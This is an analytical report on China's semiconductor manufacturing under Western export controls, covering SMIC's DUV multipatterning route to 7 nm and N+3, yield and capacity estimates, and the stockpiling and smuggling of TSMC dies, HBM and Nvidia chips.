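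ASML also had customers who paid for the machine long before it worked properly. In 2012 Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, in exchange for shares in the company. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's own spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years. Its suppliers were already among the best in the world. Zeiss made the mirrors and another German company, TRUMPF, made the lasers. TNO's *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023) recounts how the Dutch research institute helped to build the demonstration tools. When the light source fell behind schedule, ASML bought its maker, Cymer. A Chinese toolmaker would need both early funding from customers and suppliers of this quality, and before 2022 it had neither.

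### SMEE, a toolmaker with few buyers

China was trying to make its own lithography machines well before anyone blocked a sale. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American controls did not give China this ambition. In 2002 the government added lithography to its national high-technology research scheme, the 863 Program, and Shanghai Electric Group founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). SMEE's task was to build a machine that used 193 nm light without immersion. It fell well short, and in 2008 the government tried again with another scheme, the 02 Special Project.

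SMEE was meant to integrate parts developed by other organisations, as ASML does. Those organisations worked on the light source, the lenses and the moving stage that holds the wafer, and the state required them to offer SMEE their best products exclusively. According to Platonov and Zheng (2021), in *Deep Dive*, the stage maker, U-Precision, received grants of 321 million yuan in 2019, more than twice its revenue, and still had an operating loss of about 270 million yuan.

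Few customers bought the machines. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a model that used 248 nm light, then dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a 193 nm machine for the 90 nm node but, according to the AI Futures Project, has never sold it commercially. Platonov and Zheng found that SMEE's income from chipmaking machines came mainly from the simplest type, which uses 365 nm light. The company did much better in packaging lithography, where the patterns are far coarser. In 2021 it had over 80% of the Chinese market and nearly 40% of the world market.

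*China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a 2021 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the government was probably offering Chinese toolmakers more money than they could spend well. Their main obstacle was a lack of chipmakers willing to test their machines and tell them what went wrong, which takes years. Toshiba had done this for Nikon in the 1970s. But SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML, and every wafer they ran through a worse machine cost them money. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its factory.

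In 2015 the government set wider goals in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that also called for Chinese EUV machines. People usually quote its self-sufficiency targets as 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In 2020, according to De Chant, Chinese companies made only about 6% of the chips used in China, a figure that excludes foreign companies' factories there. The country spent more than $300 billion on imported chips that year, more than on foreign oil. Export controls explain little of the shortfall, because few were in force by then.

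Some people in the Chinese industry doubted the goal of self-sufficiency. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a board member of the country's semiconductor association, asked at a conference in November 2020 whether it was the right aim for a country so tied into the world's technology. A state-run newspaper had taken a different view in 2018, when it listed nearly three dozen technologies for which China depended on imports that other governments could cut off, according to *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Murdick, 2022).

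### The blocked EUV machine and Huawei's loss of TSMC

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC. The United States wanted to stop the sale but had no law to do so. Its rules at the time let it require a licence for many foreign-made products only if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell below the threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. ASML had earlier promised to buy 55% of the components from American suppliers, but that figure may have measured something other than their share of the machine's value, since a 55% share would have let the United States require a licence by itself.

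The United States instead pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government didn't renew it. According to De Chant, the United States also asked Japan to promise that its companies wouldn't sell next-generation lithography machines to China. China has never received an EUV machine from ASML.

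The United States could act more directly against Huawei, which was already on the Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei using American equipment or software. TSMC relied on American equipment, so it had to stop supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei began supporting Chinese equipment makers instead. In December the United States also added SMIC to the Entity List.

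These measures had opposite effects on demand for Chinese machines. SMIC could not get EUV machines but still had good reason to buy DUV machines from ASML, which expected its sales to China to rise in 2020. Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies, now had a strong reason to want a complete domestic supply chain.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

American officials had long tried to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Officials could previously let China buy better machines as the leaders moved to newer ones, but now any Chinese progress at the leading edge counted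 against the policy.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department put the new approach into a rule with several layers, all listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to sell China chips that combined very high computing speed with very fast links to other chips, or computers that contained them. The rule also covered such chips when a foreign factory made them with American technology, so it applied to Nvidia chips from Taiwan.
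- **Supercomputers and named organisations.** Suppliers needed a licence for items that would go into a Chinese supercomputer, and the rule widened the restrictions on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.
- **Factories.** Suppliers needed a licence to send items to any Chinese factory that made logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Officials would normally refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if it was foreign-owned.
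- **People.** American citizens and companies needed a licence to help such factories develop or make chips, even if the products they supplied were foreign.
- **Toolmakers.** Exporters needed a licence for items that China would use to develop or make its own chipmaking equipment.

Planar transistors lie flat on the wafer. From about the 16 nm node, chipmakers switched to FinFETs, which have a thin upright fin and control the current better. According to American Affairs, the factory limits were partly meant to keep Chinese firms from making this change. The toolmaker controls matched a recommendation in a 2021 report by CSET, which had warned that Chinese companies could skip years of work by importing light sources and lenses.

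The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states a military purpose for the rule, citing nuclear and missile development, battlefield decision-making, intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. The rule also covers civilian buyers, on the grounds that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries and sellers often can't tell where a product will end up. In practice, denying chips to the Chinese army and keeping the largest possible lead called for the same restrictions. But the two aims have different tests of success, because the army might get all the chips it needed from a Chinese industry that was still many years behind.

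The rule left an important gap because its provisions on foreign-made goods covered advanced chips and supercomputers, but not chipmaking machines in general. A Dutch or Japanese machine with few American parts could still go to a Chinese factory. The United States needed help from only a few countries to close this gap. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) puts the combined share of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan at over 90% of the equipment market.

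Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. Japan's took effect in July and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch controls, fully in force by January 2024, restricted ASML's more advanced immersion machines. China could still import the NXT:1980Di, the 2015 model that can make 7 nm chips by multipatterning, and ASML could still maintain the machines China had already bought. By April 2024 American officials were pressing the Dutch to end this maintenance, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

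Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China with slower links between chips, which the 2022 rule allowed. On 17 October 2023 the US government extended its chip limits to cover these versions. The United States didn't control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately until December 2024.

### What people expected before 2023

Most Western analysts thought that China would stay well behind, but few gave a date that could be checked later. In February 2021, De Chant estimated that China was five to ten years behind the leading edge and that SMIC was about four generations behind. Analysts told him that an attempt to copy ASML's machine was unlikely to work, because someone who stole all of Zeiss's secrets would still have to learn how to make the mirrors. He concluded that China was unlikely to make advanced chips soon, but he didn't specify whether 7 nm chips made without EUV would count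 as advanced.

CSET's report was a little more open to Chinese success. It said catching up would be exceptionally difficult but not impossible for a country with China's resources and political will. Success would depend on whether China could get foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, experienced engineers and chipmakers willing to work with its toolmakers.

In its 2021 survey, CSET asked seven industry experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. The AI Futures Project rightly objects that this is not a technical milestone. The question doesn't specify DUV or EUV, or whether the industry has to win customers abroad. Under a loose definition, SMEE already qualified in 2021 because it had a large share of the world market for packaging lithography. Under a stricter one, even Nikon might not qualify, since it had only 1.3% of the immersion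 market in 2024, according to figures that the AI Futures Project cites. Even if the experts gave the same date, they could have had quite different events in mind.

The experts rated skilled people as the most important bottleneck for Chinese equipment makers, about as important as investment, blueprints and existing chipmaking machines to examine combined. If they were right, the controls on machines and parts did not cover the most important input, and the ban on American help covered only some of the people who could provide those skills.

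Other forecasts were specific enough to check. The answer to a question on RAND's forecasting site about exports of chipmaking equipment to China depended on figures in five companies' public filings up to the end of 2021. Some people in the Chinese industry expected SMEE to start selling an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in the last quarter of 2021. Platonov and Zheng doubted it at the time, with good reason. SMEE's supplier had delivered a 40-watt laser, but ASML's comparable machine used a 60-watt one. The factory that would make the lenses wasn't due to be finished until September 2023.

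In March 2020, SMIC began saying publicly that it would mass-produce chips equivalent to TSMC's previous generation by the end of that year, without using EUV machines. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected the company to get as much as it could out of its existing machines, but thought it would be very hard to reach commercial yields that way.

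## Advanced chips made without EUV, 2022 to 2025

SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV, though most people outside the industry found out only when Huawei put one of its 7 nm chips in a phone. Huawei released that phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with little publicity on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and measures them, soon examined the phone and found that SMIC had made its main processor, the Kirin 9000s, on a 7 nm process called N+2. The die measured 107 square millimetres. Its features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those TechInsights had seen on 5 nm chips.

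American controls had pushed Huawei out of the market for 5G phones. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 and began 2023 hoping to sell 30 million. The controls were also meant to keep SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm. The October 2022 rule went further and tried to push Chinese chipmakers back to nodes older than 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice. Two weeks after the phone came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published a letter in which committee chairs told the Commerce Department they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by its inability to write and enforce effective rules. According to Fortune (2023), Raimondo called the reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and asked for different tools to enforce the controls.

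People in the chip industry were less surprised. A year earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* had described a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. According to Manners (2022), in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, SMIC had already been shipping the chip for a year, and its process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, wrote that well-informed people had fully expected it.

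Some doubted that SMIC's process was really 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared three of its basic spacings with those of TSMC's older 10 nm process, and found two the same and one larger. A mining chip is also easier to make than a phone processor, because it doesn't need SRAM, the dense memory that processors keep on the die. Both points gave good reason in 2022 to doubt that SMIC could make phone processors by the million. The idea that 7 nm required EUV had much less support, since TSMC had started making 7 nm chips without it in 2018. James, in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, thought journalists and politicians had got that idea from the publicity around the EUV ban.

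SMIC also had most of the machines it needed. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, but told officials to presume refusal of export licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly anything except EUV qualified, because a factory can sometimes use more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment to make 7 nm chips. The Commerce Department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS.

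Raimondo said the US had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to CNN's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. Such evidence emerged within weeks, when industry sources told CSIS that SMIC could process about 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below, a third of them at 7 nm, with a yield of roughly 50%. At CSIS's figure of 550 phone chips to a wafer, that is about 3.2 million working 7 nm chips a month, enough over a year for nearly two-thirds of the 60 million phones that Huawei reportedly expected to sell in 2024.

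But SMIC still depended on foreign equipment. It printed the chips on Dutch lithography machines and used American tools for many other steps. The title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* is misleading, because SMIC lacked only the most advanced Western equipment. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory.

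### How multipatterning works

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one printed line to the centre of the next. The smallest pitch that a single exposure can print is λ/(2·NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nm. In practice, factories print pitches no smaller than about 80 nm with a single exposure. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 40 nm, so these machines need more than one exposure to print them.

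The simplest solution is to divide the pattern between two masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks. The factory prints the first set of lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches them into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, prints the second set in the gaps and etches those. Each exposure stays within the limit, but the finished pattern has a pitch of 40 nm.

The second set of lines has to land exactly halfway between the lines of the first. Suppose the lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide and the machine prints the second set 4 nm too far to the right. The gaps then alternate between 24 nm and 16 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to touch. Using more masks makes this worse. If the machine aligns a second and a third mask to the first, each with a typical error of 3 nm, the typical error between the second and third is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 nm. Each layer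 must also line up with the layers above and below, which may have taken several passes too.

Self-aligned patterning avoids some of these errors by printing only once:

1. The factory prints temporary lines at a coarse pitch.
2. It covers them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches the film away from the flat surfaces, so that film remains only on the two sides of each line.
4. It removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines as the machine printed.
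5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer underneath.

Covering the walls with film and repeating the process doubles the number of lines again. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports signs of this in microscope images of chips made with SMIC's newest process. SMIC appears to print lines at a pitch of 128 nm and end up with upright transistor fins at a pitch of 32 nm.

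The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the machine doesn't have to align one set of lines with another. But if the film or the temporary lines are slightly too thick or too thin, the finished lines are uneven. The finest wires in SMIC's chip alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm. The method also makes only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut them into separate wires, and it has to align each mask.

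Each extra pass adds coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and measuring, so the same equipment finishes fewer wafers and each wafer costs more. Each pass can also ruin chips. A 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV, by ASML's count, and nine with EUV. If each step spoiled 0.5% of the chips, 84% would survive with DUV and 96% with EUV.

Extra passes can't fully explain SMIC's low yields, though. TSMC's early 7 nm production also used DUV, and CSIS puts its yield at 76% in 2017, compared with about 50% for SMIC in 2023. SMIC had less experience and was short of the inspection tools engineers use to diagnose problems.

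### SMIC's progress from N+2 to N+3

Huawei used N+2 for three generations of phone processor. In late 2025 it released the Kirin 9030, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made the chip on a new process, N+3. This process was denser than N+2 but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

STEEL Team and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis compared SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on N6. The table compares SMIC's processes with the nearest ones from TSMC. The N+2 figure is a rough calculation from the size of its circuit cells, which took up about 22% more area than those of N+3. The N+4 and N+5 figures are the SemiAnalysis team's estimates of what SMIC could do next without EUV.

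| SMIC process | First phone chip | Million transistors per mm² | Nearest TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 2023 | about 93 | 7 nm (2018) |
| N+3 | 2025 | 113 | N6 (2020) |
| N+4 | not yet made | 138 | 5 nm (2020) |
| N+5 | not yet made | 164 | between 5 nm and 3 nm |

SMIC was about five years behind TSMC with both N+2 and N+3, so it kept pace between 2023 and 2025 but didn't catch up. The gap may now widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 in late 2028, eight years after TSMC started making 5 nm chips. Phone chips usually move to a new process earlier than AI chips, perhaps by two years, but that would still leave SMIC about six years behind.

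Much of N+3's extra density came from tighter wiring. The pitch of the lowest wires fell from 40 nm to 32.5 nm, which is finer than the 36 nm on Intel's newest processors. Intel doesn't need such fine wires because it has moved the power supply to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front for signals. SMIC also rearranged its circuits to save space, for example by putting only two fins in each transistor and placing the electrical contact directly on top of the gate instead of beside it.

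Teardowns have produced different findings on how much SMIC improved the transistors themselves. TechInsights saw little change in their basic dimensions, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, but STEEL Team and colleagues measured a 9.5% reduction in the distance between gates.

Density is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs. The Kirin 9030 performs like the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on one watt. That difference comes partly from Huawei's designs and partly from Apple's access to newer TSMC processes. Comparing the same design made by two foundries is a fairer test of the manufacturing. In 2023 SemiAnalysis did this with a small core designed by the British firm Arm, and found that it performed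 about as well when made on SMIC's N+2 as on a 4 nm-class process from Samsung. Samsung's process was poor, but N+2 was clearly better than most people in the West had assumed.

The next steps will be harder. To reach N+4, SMIC would probably have to make its circuit cells about 13% shorter and use quadruple patterning on a wiring layer that now needs only double patterning. N+5 might require it to move the power supply to the back of the chip, as Intel has done, and to use new methods for thinning the wafer and aligning its two sides. STEEL Team and colleagues think each change is plausible but that together they would take longer, cost more and leave less room for error. James wrote in 2023 that multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, with some loss of yield and added expense. Huawei's plans for increasing density after that rely on stacking logic dies.

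### How many wafers a month

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity, so estimates come from unnamed sources and outside analysts, and they differ by more than a factor of two. At first, a shortage of other equipment limited output more than lithography did. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough immersion machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, it was processing only about 20,000 at 7 nm because it was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Multipatterning makes such a shortage worse because it uses etching and deposition for work that an EUV machine would do with light.

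SMIC got many of the missing machines in early 2025. Other Chinese factories had bought them, saying they would use them only for older types of chip, and then resold them. SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of the year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it would reach 45,000 at 7 nm and below, and called this estimate conservative. But in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the output of all Chinese factories at fewer than 20,000, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

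| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, October 2023 | SMIC, 7 nm | about 12,000 |
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, reported by TrendForce, February 2026 | all of China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |

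Some of the gap may reflect the difference between capacity and output. A factory with machines for 45,000 wafers can process far fewer while engineers install equipment and fix problems. Nikkei's figure could also be out of date, since it matches what CSIS heard more than a year earlier.

The bank UBS also gives a low estimate, according to Tom's Hardware. It puts China's existing capacity for 28 nm and below at only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, which would leave much less for 7 nm. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's sources, who thought SMIC alone had 35,000 at 14 nm and below in 2023. China's 7 nm capacity at the end of 2025 was probably between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month.

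SMIC is also losing its monopoly on 7 nm production in China. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported plans for three factories that would be dedicated to Huawei's AI chips and could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did in 2025. Controls that name SMIC will be less effective as other companies learn the same processes.

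### Why large AI dies are harder to make

Success with phone chips doesn't guarantee success with AI chips, which are much larger. In a simple model of yield, the share of dies that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area.

If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030, work, then the defect density D is −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 800-square-millimetre AI die made on the same process would have 2.08 defects on average and a yield of e^(−2.08), or about 12%. With nearly six times the area, the AI die would fail almost three times as often.

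Reported yields provide a rough check on the formula. In early 2025, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was 50% to 70% for phone chips and about 20% for the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI die of 665 square millimetres. The phone chips of the time were also close to 137 square millimetres, so the formula predicts a yield of 3% to 18% for the Ascend, which is a little too low. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none.

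The Financial Times reported a much higher Ascend yield of about 40%. CSIS's sources said this figure was wrong, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked only partly. Nvidia can sell such dies as cheaper products, but Huawei's customers had little interest in partly working dies.

A yield of 20% at this size implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects. For its largest die at the time, about 826 square millimetres, that share implies 0.11 defects per square centimetre, less than half of SMIC's figure.

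N+3 is newer and more complicated than N+2, so its yields could well be worse. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would mean low yields on large dies. Yet Epoch AI describes Huawei's Ascend 950 as an N+3 chip and dates mass production of one version, the 950PR, to the first quarter of 2026.

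Die size explains most of this conflict. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of one of 800. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the smaller dies would yield about 35%. Engineers can test dies before packaging them and throw away only the bad ones, so Huawei would use about 2,300 square millimetres of silicon for each working pair, compared with 6,400 for one working die of 800. It would also lose some chips in packaging. According to CSIS, only about 75% of Huawei's previous two-die chip, the 910C, survived that step in early 2025. Even with that loss, two small dies would use less than half as much silicon as one large die. Two months later, TechInsights itself raised the possibility in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that advanced packaging could help Huawei make up for SMIC's older process.

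A yield of 35% might ruin a foundry that had to compete with TSMC for customers, but it could still be viable in China, because Huawei can't buy from TSMC and the government is willing to subsidise production. TechInsights acknowledged that China might continue with the process even if it failed commercially.

Several teardowns have confirmed that the Kirin 9030 is an N+3 chip. The evidence that the Ascend 950 is also one is weaker, and in June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues still wrote that SMIC's advances might reach Ascend chips. No one has published a measured yield for the 950's dies. TechInsights was probably right about dies as large as Nvidia's but too pessimistic about whether Huawei could make any AI chips on N+3.

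Even poor yields would leave SMIC with enough wafers for Huawei's plans in 2026. One wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, and with a quarter of the packages failing, it would provide about 19 finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, which would take about 3,300 wafers a month, or about 9,000 if SMIC's phone-chip yield were 50% instead of 70%. Phone chips compete for the same production lines, but both figures are less than half of the low-end estimate of 20,000 wafers a month. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that high-bandwidth memory would soon replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips.

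## Stockpiles, smuggling and the shortage of memory, 2023 to 2026

Huawei's AI chips of 2024 and 2025 contained more foreign parts than they appeared to. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had obtained the dies through a front company, and Chinese firms had bought most of the memory shortly before an American rule stopped its sale. Both stocks were running out by 2026, which made it easier to see how many AI chips China could make from its own parts.

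### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but it later made AI chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched Sophgo's design, according to Reuters (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number made at more than 2.9 million, while government officials told CSIS it was more than two million. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei.

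Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, which fits Reuters' April 2025 report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was committed to obeying the law and was cooperating with the investigation.

SMIC would have struggled to make that many dies. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 dies, and that only about 16 of them worked fully when SMIC made them. At that rate, 2.9 million working dies would require about 180,000 wafers. At 20,000 wafers a month, that would take up SMIC's entire 7 nm production for nine months, leaving no capacity for phone chips.

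The TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. These chips contain about two million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, as CSIS's sources said of the 910C, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies. SMIC also made some Ascend dies, so Huawei probably still had TSMC dies at the end of 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

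Since October 2022, American rules had required a licence to make such powerful chips for any customer in China, whether or not it was connected to Huawei. Heim said that TSMC should have turned Sophgo down because the design was clearly for AI and the chips might reach a banned company. But the United States had no good system for catching front companies. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips at 7 nm or below. In January 2025, more than four years after the ban on supplying Huawei began, it issued the Foundry Rule, which set up a list of approved chip designers so that an unknown company would no longer get access by default.

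Some gaps may remain. In 2026 the House Select Committee on China complained that the rules were still unclear about unpackaged dies, which TSMC might be able to send to unapproved designers outside China without doing the checks. TSMC told investors that it couldn't fully prevent other companies from diverting its chips, according to *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* (Tom's Hardware). Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. They believed the processors were made on a 5 nm process that SMIC couldn't match. If so, Huawei was also freeing SMIC's production lines for AI chips.

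### Memory and machines bought ahead of the rules

Huawei's suppliers had months of warning before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. Bloomberg reported the plan in August 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. CSIS criticised the policy for its lack of surprise. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, seven million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had a lot to sell because Western makers of AI chips were buying little of its HBM. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks.

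A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock, or about 166 million gigabytes (GB) at 16 GB a stack. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that Huawei had used about 122 million GB by the end of 2025, including the memory in packages that failed. The rest would be enough for only about 280,000 more 910Cs.

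Chinese chipmakers also bought lithography machines before they lost access to them. The Dutch controls on immersion DUV machines didn't take full effect until January 2024, 15 months after the American rule they were meant to support. CSIS's sources said SMIC had stocked up because it expected the Dutch to act, and so had more immersion machines than its other equipment could keep up with.

The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often take six months to introduce matching controls, or never do. Chinese companies use the time to place rush orders for years' worth of equipment, and Japanese toolmakers can charge extra for fast delivery. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest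 customer. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, bought several years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, but it still wasn't on the list in September 2025.

The table shows how long the main gaps lasted.

| Foreign input | First ban or warning | Later rule fully in force | What Chinese firms had obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies for Huawei | September 2020 | January 2025 | about 2.9 million dies |
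| Immersion DUV machines | October 2022 | January 2024 | at SMIC, enough for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below |
| HBM | August 2024 | 31 December 2024 | about 13 million stacks |

Delay mattered most for the memory and the machines, which companies could mostly buy legally until the rules took effect. Huawei's purchases from TSMC were already illegal, so earlier enforcement would have helped more than a faster announcement. The machines will also last much longer than the other two stocks. A die or a memory stack goes into one chip, but a lithography machine can print wafers for many years if its owner can get spare parts and repairs.

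Some equipment reached China illegally. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay a fine of about $252 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). This was the largest fine the law allowed. It covered 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

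### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smuggled Nvidia chips have given China a lot of computing power that its own factories couldn't supply. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the United States banned the slower versions that Nvidia had been selling to China legally. By early 2024 large smuggling operations were under way. Later that year reporters from The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed deals. When smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China.

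Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only hardware that entered the country, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rented.

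Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the known cases, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and raised it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

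The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed it to vary from 10% to 80%. Other researchers have made similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the three estimates support each other less than they seem to.

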